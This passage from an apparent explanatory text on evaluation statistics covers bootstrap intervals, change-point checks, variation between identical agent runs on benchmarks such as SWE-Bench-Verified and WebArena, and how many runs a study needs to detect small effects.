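The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In a cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because several paraphrases of one question aren't independent. For a stateful evaluation, the group is a pair of runs with all its tasks. The analyst draws five pairs from the original five, with repeats allowed, calculates the mean difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

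For the differences of 2, 14, 5, 12 and 7, the bootstrap interval is 4.2 to 11.8 points, compared with 1.9 to 14.1 from the earlier calculation. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because the method can only reuse the five observed values, which probably don't include the best and worst outcomes. The bootstrap is more reliable with a few dozen runs, and is then useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as the position at which an agent's gain first passes 5 points.

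Drawing separate tasks from a stateful run would be a mistake because it would break up the history that connects them and reproduce the false precision of the 32,000 attempts.

### Checking for a sudden change

The 2 points attributed to time could be a slow drift or a single jump. A change-point check looks for the best place to divide a series in two. Suppose the stateless agents in random orders have these average scores on the ten days: 45, 43, 44, 44, 44, 46, 46, 45, 47 and 46. For each possible division, with $a$ days before it and $b$ days after, the analyst calculates

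$$\left|\bar y_{\text{after}}-\bar y_{\text{before}}\right|\sqrt{\frac{ab}{a+b}}$$

The square root gives less weight to divisions that leave only a day or two on one side. The largest value, 3.16, comes from dividing the series after day five, with an average of 44% before the division and 46% after it.

To see whether chance could produce this, the analyst shuffles the ten days many times and records the largest value across the nine divisions for each shuffle. About 3% of shuffles reach 3.16, so the p-value is about 0.03 when the analyst has searched all nine divisions. Testing only the division after day five would give a p-value of 0.016, which would be appropriate if the provider had announced an update for that night.

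The check would also give its largest value near the middle for a steady rise, so it can't prove there was a jump. The evaluator can use it to decide which dates to look up in the provider's changelog. It works better on stateless scores than on stateful ones, because a stateful agent's results depend on one another and shuffling its days would produce series that no real run could generate.

### How much identical runs vary

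All these methods depend on how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest direct measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench-Verified, with two kinds of agent software and two settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

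Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and were typically 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six, and many published improvements are no larger than 3 points.

Runs still diverged with the randomness set to zero, usually within the first 1% of the text, because of small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source files. The first looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

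These agents carried nothing from one problem to the next. If an agent had the same 34% chance of solving each of 500 independent problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but one combination with that average had a standard deviation of only 1.5. Every run contains the same problems, so differences in difficulty don't add to the variation between runs. Treating the tasks as independent draws therefore overestimates the error for a stateless agent on a fixed benchmark, as NIST also notes. The error can be underestimated when an agent has memory and when repeated attempts share that memory.

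Variation can be much larger in long, difficult work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many configurations of agents on four tasks, and 42% of the combinations of configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others. The study measures the reliability of a single run with the intraclass correlation, the share of score variation that comes from lasting differences between configurations. Averaging $n$ runs raises a reliability of $\rho$ to $n\rho/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, so if one run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.8.

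Ye and colleagues provide the most relevant test for memory systems. In the default order, the average success rate on WebArena was 1.5 points higher in three runs with ReasoningBank than in three runs without memory. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, gave p = 0.23. If memory made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in almost a quarter of such comparisons. The result doesn't show that memory was useless, because with so few runs the 95% interval extends about 3 points or more in each direction, making a loss of 1 point and a gain of 4 both plausible.

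The researchers later added three more runs of each version. With those included, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. The gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst runs on the shopping tasks also grew, from 3.2 points to 8.0. Adding runs is good practice if the number is fixed beforehand, but someone who keeps adding them until the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

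Ye and colleagues also tested a third memory system, which stores its lessons in files, on simulated office work with two models. Memory slightly lowered both models' overall scores and increased the variation between runs in 10 of 16 comparisons. In one set of tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.7 to 14.1 points.

Planning a study with the paper's standard deviations requires first increasing them by about a fifth. On one set of 48 tasks, the three runs without memory differed by at most one task. The usual sample formula gives a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the paper's figure is 0.98, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two. The smaller figure correctly describes those three runs but underestimates how much new runs would vary.

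### How many runs would detect a 3-point effect

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs each of two agents needs:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

$\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a 2-point difference with a standard deviation of 1.5 takes nine runs of each agent. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

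The formula also shows that the ReasoningBank test was underpowered. A p-value of 0.07 from six runs of each version implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.4 points would take about 12 runs of each version.

With paired runs, the factor of 2 disappears and $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the invented example that was about 5 points. To detect a 3-point learning effect, the evaluator needs

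$$n\geq\left(\frac{2.8\times5}{3}\right)^2\approx 22 \text{ pairs}$$

This number is slightly too low because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows how much the runs vary. The table corrects for having to estimate that variation.

| Standard deviation of paired differences | Pairs, simple formula | Pairs, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 6 |
| 3 points | 8 | 10 |
| 5 points | 22 | 24 |
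| 8 points | 56 | 58 |

So the example needs 24 pairs, or 48 runs. With only five pairs, an effect would have to be at least 8 or 9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Comparing the agents only on the second half of their runs can roughly halve the number of pairs needed. The difference-in-differences combines four noisy averages, one for each half of each run, while the second-half gain, 58% minus 50%, uses only two. If chance affects the halves independently and about equally, the variance is half as large, so 12 to 14 pairs would be enough. Subtracting the first-half difference is useful when the two agents might differ from the start, but here they are identical copies on the same tasks. The subtraction would still remove the effect of a problem that affects one agent throughout, such as a slow server.

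The standard deviation is the weak point of any such plan. Messing suggests running a small pilot study to find out where the variation comes from before spending the main budget. A pilot of five pairs is better than a guess, but if it estimates the standard deviation at 5 points, the 95% interval is roughly 3 to 14, and the study might need anywhere from 10 pairs to nearly 180. A sensible evaluator would plan for a standard deviation above the pilot's estimate, or fix a rule in advance for updating the number of runs without looking at the size of the effect.

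Software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered errors and estimates the required sample by formula or simulation. Its power calculation counts test items, so an evaluator testing a stateful agent has to apply the same method to runs. To do this, the evaluator uses the mixed-effects model to simulate a few thousand complete studies, with a true effect of 3 points and realistic variation between runs, and analyses each one exactly as planned. The share of simulated studies whose interval excludes zero estimates the chance that the real study will detect an effect of that size.
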